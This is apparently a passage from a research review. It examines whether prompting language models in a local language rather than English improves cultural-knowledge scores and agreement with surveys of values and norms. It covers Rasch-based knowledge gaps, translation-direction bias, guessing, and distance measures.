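| *CulturALL* | 14 languages, all levels | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Scenarios with factual answers | Often not | +8.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese (mostly high) | Several | Open answers, rated against a reference | Often | Local language generally ahead, less so for common sense |
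| Choi and colleagues | Spanish, French, German (high) | Ten frontier models | Noticing a taboo | Local details in the scenario | +0.9 to +6.3 |
| Choi and colleagues | Turkish, Korean, Hindi, Japanese (mixed) | Same | Same | Same | −4.2 to −1.3 |
| Dai and colleagues | Japanese (high) | Gemma3-27B | Choosing an emotion | No | −13.7 |
| Spliethöver and colleagues | English, Dutch, Chinese (high) | Three small models and GPT-5.2 | Judging stereotypes | Yes | No consistent direction |

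Whether a question names the country does not explain the differences in results well. Among the studies that named it, scores were higher in the local language in some and lower in others. The two studies that relied most on language as a cue, CulturALL and the emotion benchmark, also had opposite results.

The amount of text available in a language explains the scores somewhat better. English prompts tend to score higher than prompts in low-resource languages on factual questions. But the local language's largest advantage in the table is for Indonesian, which has less text than Chinese, and English's largest advantage is over Japanese, which has a great deal of text.

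The results differ most clearly by type of task. Models usually did better in the local language when they had to supply or choose a local fact, provided they were strong enough in that language. The local language gave no consistent advantage when they had to judge an emotion, judge a stereotype or notice a taboo. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that translation into English helps on many standard tasks but that the native language is more promising for questions that depend on culture. The newer results suggest that this category is too broad, since reading emotions and recognising stereotypes also depend on culture.

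On factual questions, the effect of prompt language depends most on how strong the model is. INCLUDE-2.0 shows this most clearly because it tested frontier and open-weight models on the same exam questions, and prompt language mostly shifted the two groups' scores in opposite directions.

Marking could explain part of the difference between the factual tests and the tests of judgement. In the factual tests with free answers, a correct English answer can lose a point because it doesn't match the translated list. This can't happen in the same way in the tests of judgement, where models choose from fixed labels or a judge looks for one particular warning. INCLUDE-2.0 is a useful check because it asks factual questions with fixed options, and the frontier models tested on it still did better in the original language. Faults in the English translations might explain the smaller of these gaps,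 but probably not a gap of 9.7 points.

No study in the table gave the same models both factual questions and tests of judgement in the same languages. Choi and colleagues' materials would allow this comparison, because their 200 direct requests cover the same customs as their longer scenarios. Running both sets in English and the local language would show whether the gap changes when the task requires noticing a custom as well as knowing it.

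## Separating skill in a language from access to cultural knowledge

A model's raw score on cultural questions reflects both its skill in the language and its access to cultural knowledge. Zhang and colleagues made the largest attempt to separate the two. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, including Telugu, Nepali, Chinese and French, on both culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions. They asked each question in the local language and in English. Four of the models were closed (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), 70 were open models trained on many languages, and five were open models adapted to a single language.

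The multiple-choice questions came from regional exam collections for the cultural set and from Global-MMLU for the culture-agnostic set. The team took the most probable option as an open model's answer, while closed models wrote out their answers. The team kept only models that got more than 35% right on every set, since scores close to the 25% expected from guessing are of little use for measuring either skill.

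### From right answers to ability

Percentages are awkward for this comparison because the same loss of skill costs more points at some scores than at others. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It places the ability of each test-taker (θ) and the difficulty of each question (b) on one scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

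**Chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))**

As *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) explains, the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Other differences give:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Losing one unit of ability lowers a model's score by 23 percentage points if the score starts at 50%, but by only 15 if it starts at 88% and 7 if it starts at 12%.

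Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer estimates both. It starts with rough values, calculates the chance that each model answers each question correctly, and adjusts the values until those chances fit the record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. For each language, every model gets four abilities, one for each combination of question type and prompt language. Each question gets one difficulty, which the method assumes is the same in both languages.

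Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.5, and a model has an ability of 1.0 in English and 0.3 in Greek. Ability minus difficulty is 0.5 in English and −0.2 in Greek, a gap of 0.7. The gap would be the same at any other difficulty, so the team can compare the language gap on hard questions about Greek history with the gap on easier science questions.

Within a single set of questions, the estimated abilities have an average correlation of 0.996 with ordinary accuracy. Using the ability scale instead of accuracy matters only when one gap is subtracted from another.

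### The three gaps

Zhang and colleagues define:

- **GlobalGap** = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions
- **LocalGap** = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions
- **KnowledgeGap** = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The first two are language gaps. The KnowledgeGap is the culture effect, measured in units of ability instead of percentage points. The table shows the averages by resource level, from lowest to highest. The last two columns convert these averages into local-language scores for a model that gets 50% in English.

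| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | Culture-agnostic score | Culture-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 | 23% | 43% |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 | 28% | 44% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 | 32% | 48% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 | 37% | 55% |

In the lowest group, the difference is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. A model that scores 50% in English on both kinds of question would score 23% on the culture-agnostic ones in Telugu or Nepali and 43% on the cultural ones. In the highest group, the difference is +0.22 − (−0.54) = +0.76, which the paper reports as 0.77 because it rounds the figures separately. In this group, the same model would score 37% on culture-agnostic questions and 55% on cultural ones.

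The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations, including many where the model scored higher on the cultural questions in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local facts are usually easier to reach through the local language, but that weak proficiency in that language hides this.

One result fits this conclusion poorly. Across the 13 languages, the GlobalGap and LocalGap both rose with resource level (correlations of 0.84 and 0.69), but the KnowledgeGap did not (−0.30). If models learn to recall local facts in a language by reading text in it, the KnowledgeGap should be larger in languages with more text. A gap of similar size everywhere could come from how the team built the test.

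### Origin, size and adaptation

Models did better in the language of the region where their developers are based:

| Developers' region and language tested | Models from the region | LocalGap: from the region | LocalGap: other models | KnowledgeGap: from the region | KnowledgeGap: other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese | 6 | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 2 | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
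| France, French | 3 | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
| Europe, four languages | 2 | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.64 |

These differences are the best evidence in the study that access to knowledge matters. All the models answered the same questions in the same translations, so a bad translation should affect both groups about equally and explain little of the difference between them. But the groups are small, and Chinese developers may be more likely to have trained their models on the Chinese exam questions.

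Larger models tended to have a higher LocalGap. It rose steeply with size in the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, gently in Gemma 3 and hardly at all in Qwen 3. The KnowledgeGap also grew overall but less steadily, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked at around 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising LocalGap to weak proficiency handicapping larger models less. *INCLUDE-2.0* tested for this effect in open models on region-agnostic questions and found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language narrows with size.

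The five adapted models had an average LocalGap of +0.41 in their target languages, 0.52 higher than general models in the same languages. Their GlobalGap was 0.35 higher but still negative. Compared with general models, the KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 higher for the two Greek models and the Polish one, and 0.16 lower for the Persian and Arabic ones. Adaptation may therefore have improved proficiency in every case but access to local knowledge only in some. A better test would compare each adapted model with the one it was built from, as the Basque experiment did, rather than with an average of other models.

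The four closed models had some of the smallest proficiency losses. For most languages, they answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English, so this advantage was visible without any correction.

### Translation in opposite directions

The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. Any translation loss therefore lowers the local-language score on the first set and the English score on the second.

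Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how much this could matter, but the algebra is short. Suppose translation in either direction costs the equivalent of *t* units of ability. Then:

- measured GlobalGap = true GlobalGap − *t*
- measured LocalGap = true LocalGap + *t*
- measured KnowledgeGap = true KnowledgeGap + 2*t*

A model with no special access to local facts in the local language would still show a KnowledgeGap of 2*t*. For the highest-resource group, a *t* of about 0.39 would account for the whole gap of 0.77. This *t* equals a loss of roughly 10 points for a model at 50%. For Telugu and Nepali, *t* would have to be about 0.48, or 12 points, to account for the whole gap.

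The two losses need not be equal, since only their sum matters. Native speakers removed poor translations from the cultural set, so the loss there may be small. If that loss were zero, the loss from translating out of English would have to be 0.77 units, or 18 points at 50%, to explain the gap in the highest group.

The Rasch analysis can't detect this problem because it assumes that translation leaves each question's difficulty unchanged, so it attributes any average loss from translation to the model's ability in that language. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with the native speakers' ratings, but those ratings cover only the cultural questions, and a faithful translation can still be harder to answer.

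Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested the assumption on about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used 400 Global-MMLU questions in seven languages and 250 maths word problems in 11, and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. Because some languages are harder for models overall, the researchers first aligned the difficulty scales using the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

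After this adjustment, 31.8% of the Global-MMLU questions and 48.3% of the maths problems were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, 69% of the Global-MMLU questions were. The average shift would change the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points on a question that was moderately hard for the model.

The assumption is therefore wrong for many individual questions. This doesn't show how large *t* is, because some questions become easier and others harder, and these changes can cancel out over 2,058 questions. The adjustment also removes any loss that affects all questions in a language equally, which is the kind that would inflate the KnowledgeGap.

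### How large the translation loss is likely to be

Most translations of the culture-agnostic questions were unedited output from Google Translate. In *MultiLoKo*, the three strongest models scored 4.4 to 5.8 points lower with Google Translate than with human translation. They scored about 34%, so the loss was about 0.2 to 0.27 units of ability. Thellmann and colleagues estimated a loss of 4.3 points for DeepL, which would be about 0.17 units for a model scoring 50%.

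Translation into English may also lower scores. On region-agnostic questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*, such as maths and physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original languages than in English, GPT-5.5 2.7 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 1.0 point higher. These models are unlikely to know the other 90 or so languages better than English, and local facts shouldn't matter for such questions. The most likely explanations are that the English translations lost information and that the models had memorised the original questions. For Gemini, the difference is 0.33 units. The cultural questions in Zhang and colleagues' study had better-checked translations, so their loss should be smaller.

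Other evidence points to a smaller *t*. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave two models questions from PISA, an international school test, in 43 languages. Neither model was less accurate on machine translations than on human ones, though both kinds of translation could still lower accuracy.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) also used two tests translated in opposite directions. MMLU was professionally translated into Spanish, and a private Spanish university entrance exam was professionally translated into English. On average, the 16 models in the results scored 3.8 points lower in Spanish than in English on MMLU, and 0.4 points higher in Spanish on the entrance exam. The difference between these gaps is 4.2 points, or about 0.19 units.

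The exam covers 11 school subjects, so most of this difference probably isn't cultural. DeepSeek-R1-70B also scored 17 points higher in Spanish on the exam, far from the pattern of the other models, and the figure falls to about 0.14 when that model is excluded. The direction of translation therefore seems to produce at most about a quarter of a KnowledgeGap of 0.77 when professional translators work between English and Spanish.

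For well-resourced languages, the translation loss in both directions plausibly totals between 0.2 and 0.5, which would leave a real but much smaller KnowledgeGap. For Telugu and Nepali, the loss could be large enough to explain the whole gap, because machine translation is less reliable in those languages. The largest loss for a single language in *MultiLoKo* was 22 points, which would be more than enough.

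### Memorised questions

Memorisation could inflate the KnowledgeGap too, since a model that has seen an MMLU question in English may not recognise it in Nepali.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions in existing text and classed 13.8% as contaminated. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area. For a model with 50% accuracy, that is a rise of 0.12 to 0.22 log-odds units. In a separate test on 100 questions, six models lost an average of 7 percentage points when the questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly.

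How much this inflates the KnowledgeGap depends on whether memorised answers carry over to other languages. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on memorised answers by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". They report larger losses on questions in their original language. But averaging the published MMLU figures gives nearly the same relative loss in English (57%) and Spanish (58%). Either memorisation wasn't the main cause of the losses, or answers memorised in English also helped models in Spanish, though they might help less in Telugu.

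Memorised regional exams would also push the KnowledgeGap upwards, by raising the LocalGap.

### Guessing on hard questions

The Rasch model also ignores guessing. Its formula allows the chance of a right answer to fall almost to zero, but a model guessing at random on a question with four options still has a 25% chance of being right. Dhar and colleagues describe a fuller version that adds a minimum chance of guessing correctly and a "discrimination" value for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Zhang and colleagues compared four variants of their own model, but none included either addition.

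If the cultural questions are harder, guessing can create a KnowledgeGap. In this invented example, weak proficiency costs a model exactly one unit of ability on both sets:

| | English score | Local-language score | Gap in the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, culture-agnostic questions | 80% | 63% | −0.86 |
| Harder, culture-specific questions | 53% | 39% | −0.59 |

The Rasch model would give a KnowledgeGap of +0.27, although the true figure is zero, because lucky guesses hide more of the loss on the harder set. All four scores pass the 35% filter, so it wouldn't prevent this. The problem should be worst in low-resource languages, where models lose the most. In languages where models score higher on the local version of the cultural questions, as in Chinese and French, guessing would make that advantage look smaller.

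### A comparison with less translation bias

The closest thing to a replication comes from *INCLUDE-2.0*. Both its regional and its region-agnostic questions went from the local languages into English, so translation loss mostly cancels out. The paper doesn't report the culture effect in this form, but its accuracy figures are enough to calculate it, in percentage points:

| Model | Language gap: region-agnostic | Language gap: region-anchored | Language gap: region-embedded | Culture effect: anchored | Culture effect: embedded |
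|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 | −0.9 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +5.2 |

The culture effect is close to zero for well-documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, and 5 to 8 points for knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs. For questions about local rules, such as speed limits, it is 1.5 to 2.4 points for three of the models and 7.2 points for Claude.

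This pattern makes sense if models learn well-documented facts from text in many languages and local customs mostly from text in one language. It also suggests that "cultural knowledge" is too broad a category to have a single KnowledgeGap. On the ability scale, the effect for region-embedded questions is roughly 0.2 to 0.35, less than half the 0.77 that Zhang and colleagues found for their highest resource group. The models, languages and questions also differ, so translation direction may not be the only reason for the difference in effect size.

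Even this smaller effect may be an overestimate. Local terms are harder to translate than equations, so the translation loss is probably larger for region-embedded questions and doesn't cancel completely. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions. The labelling instructions put any question that fits none of the first three categories into the region-embedded one, which could include questions about a language's grammar that can become unanswerable when translated into English.

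*INCLUDE-2.0* has its own measure, which seems to show the opposite. It is the share of questions a model answered correctly in English but got wrong in the original language. For Qwen 3-32B, this was 32.7% of region-specific questions and 26.9% of region-agnostic ones. The 5.8-point difference looks like regional knowledge that the model can access only in English, and the difference was positive for 16 of the 20 open models.

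But it leaves out questions that a model got right only in the original language. Lucky guesses also distort it. Qwen scored lower on region-specific questions, so more of its right answers in English were probably guesses, and a guess is less likely than a known answer to be right a second time. Subtracting the same model's ordinary gaps between languages gives a culture effect of about 4 points in favour of the original languages.

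### A design that would decide it

A better test would have people write questions about both societies in both languages. To compare Greek and English, for example, one group would write in Greek and another in English, and each would cover Greece, Britain, and subjects that depend on neither country. Translators would then put every question into the other language, and models would answer both versions.

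The table shows the expected language gap (Greek minus English) for each set, where *p* is the model's general difference in proficiency, *k* is the advantage of Greek for facts about Greece, *m* is the advantage of English for facts about Britain, and *t* is the translation loss.

| Questions about | Written in Greek | Written in English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | *p* + *k* + *t* | *p* + *k* − *t* | *p* + *k* |
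| Britain | *p* − *m* + *t* | *p* − *m* − *t* | *p* − *m* |
| Neither country | *p* + *t* | *p* − *t* | *p* |

Averaging across each row removes the translation loss, and subtracting the last row's average from the first's leaves *k*, the effect the KnowledgeGap is meant to capture. The difference between the two middle columns is 2*t*, so the test would also measure the translation loss rather than assume it. If translation into English is more reliable than translation out of it, every row's average shifts by the same amount and the subtraction still works, unless the imbalance varies by topic.

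Zhang and colleagues' study has only two of these six cells: Greek questions about Greece and English questions about neither country. Subtracting one from the other gives *k* + 2*t*. *MultiLoKo* has locally written questions in English and 30 other languages, with human translations in both directions, but each language's questions are about its speakers' interests. With Polish in place of Greek, for example, subtracting the gap on the questions written in English from the gap on those written in Polish would give *k* + *m* + 2*t*. Ying and colleagues tested questions about both societies in both languages, but all the questions came from a common template.

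The questions would have to be new and kept private, so that models couldn't have memorised them. They should name the country and have answer options of similar difficulty. Distinguishing a five-point effect from zero takes about 800 questions of each kind by the earlier rough formula, far more than the 73 cultural questions that Zhang and colleagues had for Japanese. The hardest part may be finding people who can write naturally in English about everyday life in Greece, or in Telugu about Britain.

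Existing data allows an easier check. *INCLUDE-2.0* has region-agnostic questions from local exams and covers all 13 languages that Zhang and colleagues tested. If these questions replaced the Global-MMLU ones, both sets would be translated in the same direction. If the KnowledgeGap then fell from 0.77 to around 0.3, the choice of control questions would probably account for more than half of the original figure.

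## Comparing answers about values and norms with surveys of people

Unlike most of the questions so far, questions about how important religion is in life or how acceptable it is to laugh on a bus have no right answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. To test the effect of prompt language, they check, for example, whether the model's answers are closer to those of people in Turkey when the question is in Turkish than when the same question is in English.

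The survey data usually comes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and collects answers from more than 1,000 people per country. Combined with its European counterpart, it covers 92 countries, and its samples are representative in gender, age, education and religion. Even so, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether the answers can be compared between countries.

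### Measuring the distance

A typical study proceeds as follows:

1. Choose survey questions that people in several countries have answered.
2. Put them to a model in English and in each country's language, with the same answer options.
3. Calculate how far the model's answers in each language are from those of people in the country.
4. Compare the two distances.

The last step is easy to skip because a changed answer looks like a result in itself. Suppose people in Turkey average 4 on a ten-point scale, and a model answers 6 in English and 8 in Turkish. The Turkish answer is further from the local average than the English one. If the model had answered 2 in Turkish, it would have moved in the right direction but overshot, ending up as far from the average as the English answer.

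Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers to political questions that were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The study linked this difference to state-controlled media in the training data, so the Chinese answers may reflect what the government publishes rather than what people in China think.

Studies also measure distance in different ways. Take a question with options numbered 1 to 4, where half the people in a country choose 1 and the other half choose 4. A model that splits its answers evenly between 2 and 3 agrees with nobody, but its score depends on the measure:

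| Measure | What it compares | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | The two averages, which are both 2.5 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | How far answers would have to move along the scale to match | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | The share choosing each option, whatever the order of the options | 0 |

### Why a national average is a weak standard

People's opinions are often split too. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compiles survey data in which 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians ranked a strong economy above a good democracy. A model that always gave the same answer would disagree with about half the people in Turkey, whichever answer it gave.

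Comparing averages also favors models that give neutral answers. On a ten-point scale, a model that answers 5.5 to every question in every language scores at least 0.72 on the first measure whenever the national average is between 3 and 8. This matters in practice because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) found in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics.

Survey questions can differ between countries. The English version of the World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex". According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the German version asks about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one about sex outside marriage. Some of the difference between Germans' and Egyptians' answers may therefore come from the wording. The difference in wording also gives prompts in the local language an advantage unrelated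 to access to culture, because a model prompted with the official Arabic text, unlike one prompted in English, answers the same question as the Egyptians.

### Changing only the language

Later work followed the pattern set by Durmus and colleagues, who asked a single Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's international surveys. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. To test the effect of language, they had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations.

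Translating the questions did not make the model answer more like people in those countries. Even in Russian, its answers were closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. Asking in English how someone from Russia would respond worked much better on average, but it could overshoot. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% when the prompt named no country and 73.9% when it named Russia.

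That was one model from 2023, trained mostly on English. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that a model's answers to the same question could reflect different values in Chinese and in English.

The best-known claim that language alone shifts a model's values comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. The answers were more interdependent (giving more weight to relationships and the group) and more holistic (paying more attention to context) in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan, where Lu works, describes the first set of values as common in China and the second as common in the United States.

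In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. The original items were not public, so they wrote new ones based on the same psychological scales. They ran four main experiments on eight models, with 30 to 60 items per experiment, and concluded that the language of the prompt had a minimal effect.

Their results are still compatible with a modest effect of language. Language made a statistically significant difference in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, where chance would produce one or two. In one experiment, the prompts in both languages told the models to respond as an average Chinese person, so the English prompts also contained the cue that the Chinese language was supposed to provide. The models also had to give reasons for their answers, which Lu and colleagues had not required.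 The replication does show that the effect is unreliable across models and tasks. Testing whether more holistic answers are also closer to those of people in China would require their answers to the same items.

### Language compared with naming the culture

Instead of changing the language of a prompt, researchers can name a country in it. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models, when prompted in English, gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming another culture could reproduce real differences between countries.

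Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the two methods directly. They took 39 items from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey by Geert Hofstede, who studied national differences in workplace values. They put these to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country, in four versions:

- the local language, with no perspective
- the local language, from the perspective of "a human"
- the local language, from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person
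- English, from the perspective of a Turkish person

The second version helps separate the effect of naming a culture from the effect of asking for any perspective. The team ran each prompt 12 times per model and collected 332,640 replies, mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier. Native speakers checked the translations, which used the surveys' official versions where these existed.

Prompting in the local language and naming the culture both changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to those of local people. Combining the two worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. The answers stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt.

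Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, again in the official translations, with eight models and ten countries. The models had to estimate what percentage of answers each option would get, and the team scored these estimates with the Wasserstein distance. Switching to the local language improved agreement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The published scores for two countries show how the methods combine:

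| Prompt | China, all eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, naming the country and using the local language helped about equally, and doing both helped more than either alone. For GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, naming the country helped most, and also using the local language added almost nothing. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found the same pattern.

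Both studies included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, so the strength of the models can't fully explain why the results disagree. The form of the answer may matter more. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked for a single number, which can't show how opinion within a country is divided, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for percentages.

The way the prompt names a country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four models on 101 questions in 13 pairings of language and country. For three of the models, the best method was to ask how people in the country would answer, rather than to say that the user lived there or to have the model play a local person. These cues sometimes moved the models' answers away from those of local people.

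### Adding the local language when the country is named

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked about conduct instead of broad values. Their survey data came from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated from −2.5 to +2.5 how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of 10 situations. On average, students made up 70% of a society's sample, so the data were far from representative, though the societies' averages on three broader values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. The surveys in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia left out the questions about kissing, the behaviour on which models best distinguished the other societies.

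Four models estimated the average rating that people in a named society would give. With English prompts, the models made societies look too similar: the differences between them were less than half as large as in the survey. The team then repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations:

| Model | Average error, English | Average error, local language | Share of surveyed variation, English | Share of surveyed variation, local language | Missing variation restored |
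|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 46% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 41% | 72% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 41% | 82% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.84 | 47% | 58% | 22% |

The error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. For three of the four models, the 95% interval includes an increase in error, and for the fourth, GPT-5, it starts at zero. Claude recovered the most variation but its error fell the least, so much of the variation it added did not match the survey answers.

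One likely reason is that each language affects how a model uses the rating scale. If a model tends to give higher numbers in German, Germany will look more permissive than Turkey whatever the model has learned about either. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. They measured how much of the surveyed difference between the countries each model reproduced, where 1 would be all of it and 0 none. The middle column below averages their results for the four languages:

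| Model | English | One language for all four countries, average | Each country in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Two of the models did no better when prompted in each country's own language than in English, and the other two did somewhat better, but none of the changes is clearly different from zero. GPT-5.4 did slightly better when it answered about all four countries in German (0.39) than when it answered about each in that country's language, so its gain over English can't come mainly from matching the language to the country.

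Comparing the last two columns comes closer to isolating an effect of culture. Both use the same four languages, so a model's general weakness in those languages should affect both scores about equally. The own-language score is higher for every model, which suggests that matching the language to the country helps a little. The evidence is weak, because it comes from only four countries and 28 usable scenarios.

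Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference the survey found between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Zahraei and colleagues found a loss from local languages in their study of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Their score uses the difference in averages:

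**Agreement = 1 − |model's answer − national average| ÷ length of the scale**

If the national average is 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.050 on average across 26 models, which is 0.45 points on that scale. All these prompts named a nationality, and either told the model to imagine being a local person or asked how an average one would respond:

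| Change in agreement | Arabic | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine being a local person | −0.016 | −0.036 | −0.054 |
| How would an average local person respond? | −0.033 | −0.092 | −0.076 |

The overall figure of 0.050 appears to weight the three languages equally, although Arabic represents 14 of the 16 countries. The loss was therefore closer to 0.025 for most countries in the study.

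Prompting in Arabic also made the countries look more alike. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English, although people in those countries gave different answers. This may not conflict with the finding that local languages restored variation in everyday norms, because most of the 16 societies studied did not share a language with any of the others. In that test, any quirk of a language would make its society stand out, whereas a quirk of Arabic would affect all 14 countries.

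### Why the results differ

Three of the studies express agreement as a share of the response scale, or in a form that converts to it, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Effect of switching to the local language | Effect of naming the culture in English |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kaneko and Chu, China | +0.024, with or without the country named | +0.023 |
| Liu, Kaneko and Chu, Germany | +0.020 without the country named, +0.016 with it | +0.020 |
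| Eriksson and colleagues | +0.004 to +0.022, society named | Not tested against surveys |
| Zahraei and colleagues | −0.050, nationality named | +0.020 to +0.030 on most questions, +0.031 to +0.081 on sensitive ones |

Naming the culture helped in both studies that measured it on this scale, about as much as using the local language or more. The effect of language was smaller or less consistent. The largest gain from language, 0.024, is only about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

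The language of a prompt matters as a clue to the country mainly when the prompt doesn't name the country. When it does, language can help only by making it easier for the model to recall relevant knowledge or by matching the wording of the questions that people answered. GPT-5's scores for China fit this explanation, since prompting in Chinese raised agreement with the survey answers by 0.025 when the country wasn't named and by 0.003 when it was. However, the average gain for China across all eight models was the same whether or not the prompt named the country, which doesn't fit.

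Proficiency probably explains part of the loss in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested mostly large models in eight languages with plenty of digital text, including Chinese, German and Spanish. Many of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They say they can't separate cultural understanding from general skill in these languages, though models built for Arabic did worse too. None of these researchers gave the models culture-agnostic questions in the same languages, so none could calculate the culture effect as defined at the start. Adding a few hundred translated arithmetic or science questions would easily fill this gap.

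Whether local languages improved agreement correlates fairly closely with where the translations came from. The studies that found an improvement took at least some of their wording from the surveys themselves. Local languages did not help in the studies that used a model's translations, which came from the tested model in Durmus and colleagues' study and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zahraei and colleagues'. The studies differ in many other ways, so the translations may not be the cause. A researcher could test this by giving one model the same questions in both the official translation and a new one.

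The choice of measure can reverse a result within one study. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking models how an average person would respond brought their average answers closer to the surveys than asking them to imagine being that person. But it also narrowed the spread of answers, and the Jensen-Shannon measure of distance from the surveys rose from 0.435 to 0.451. A developer would therefore prefer the first prompt for getting a single typical answer and the second for reproducing a range of opinion.

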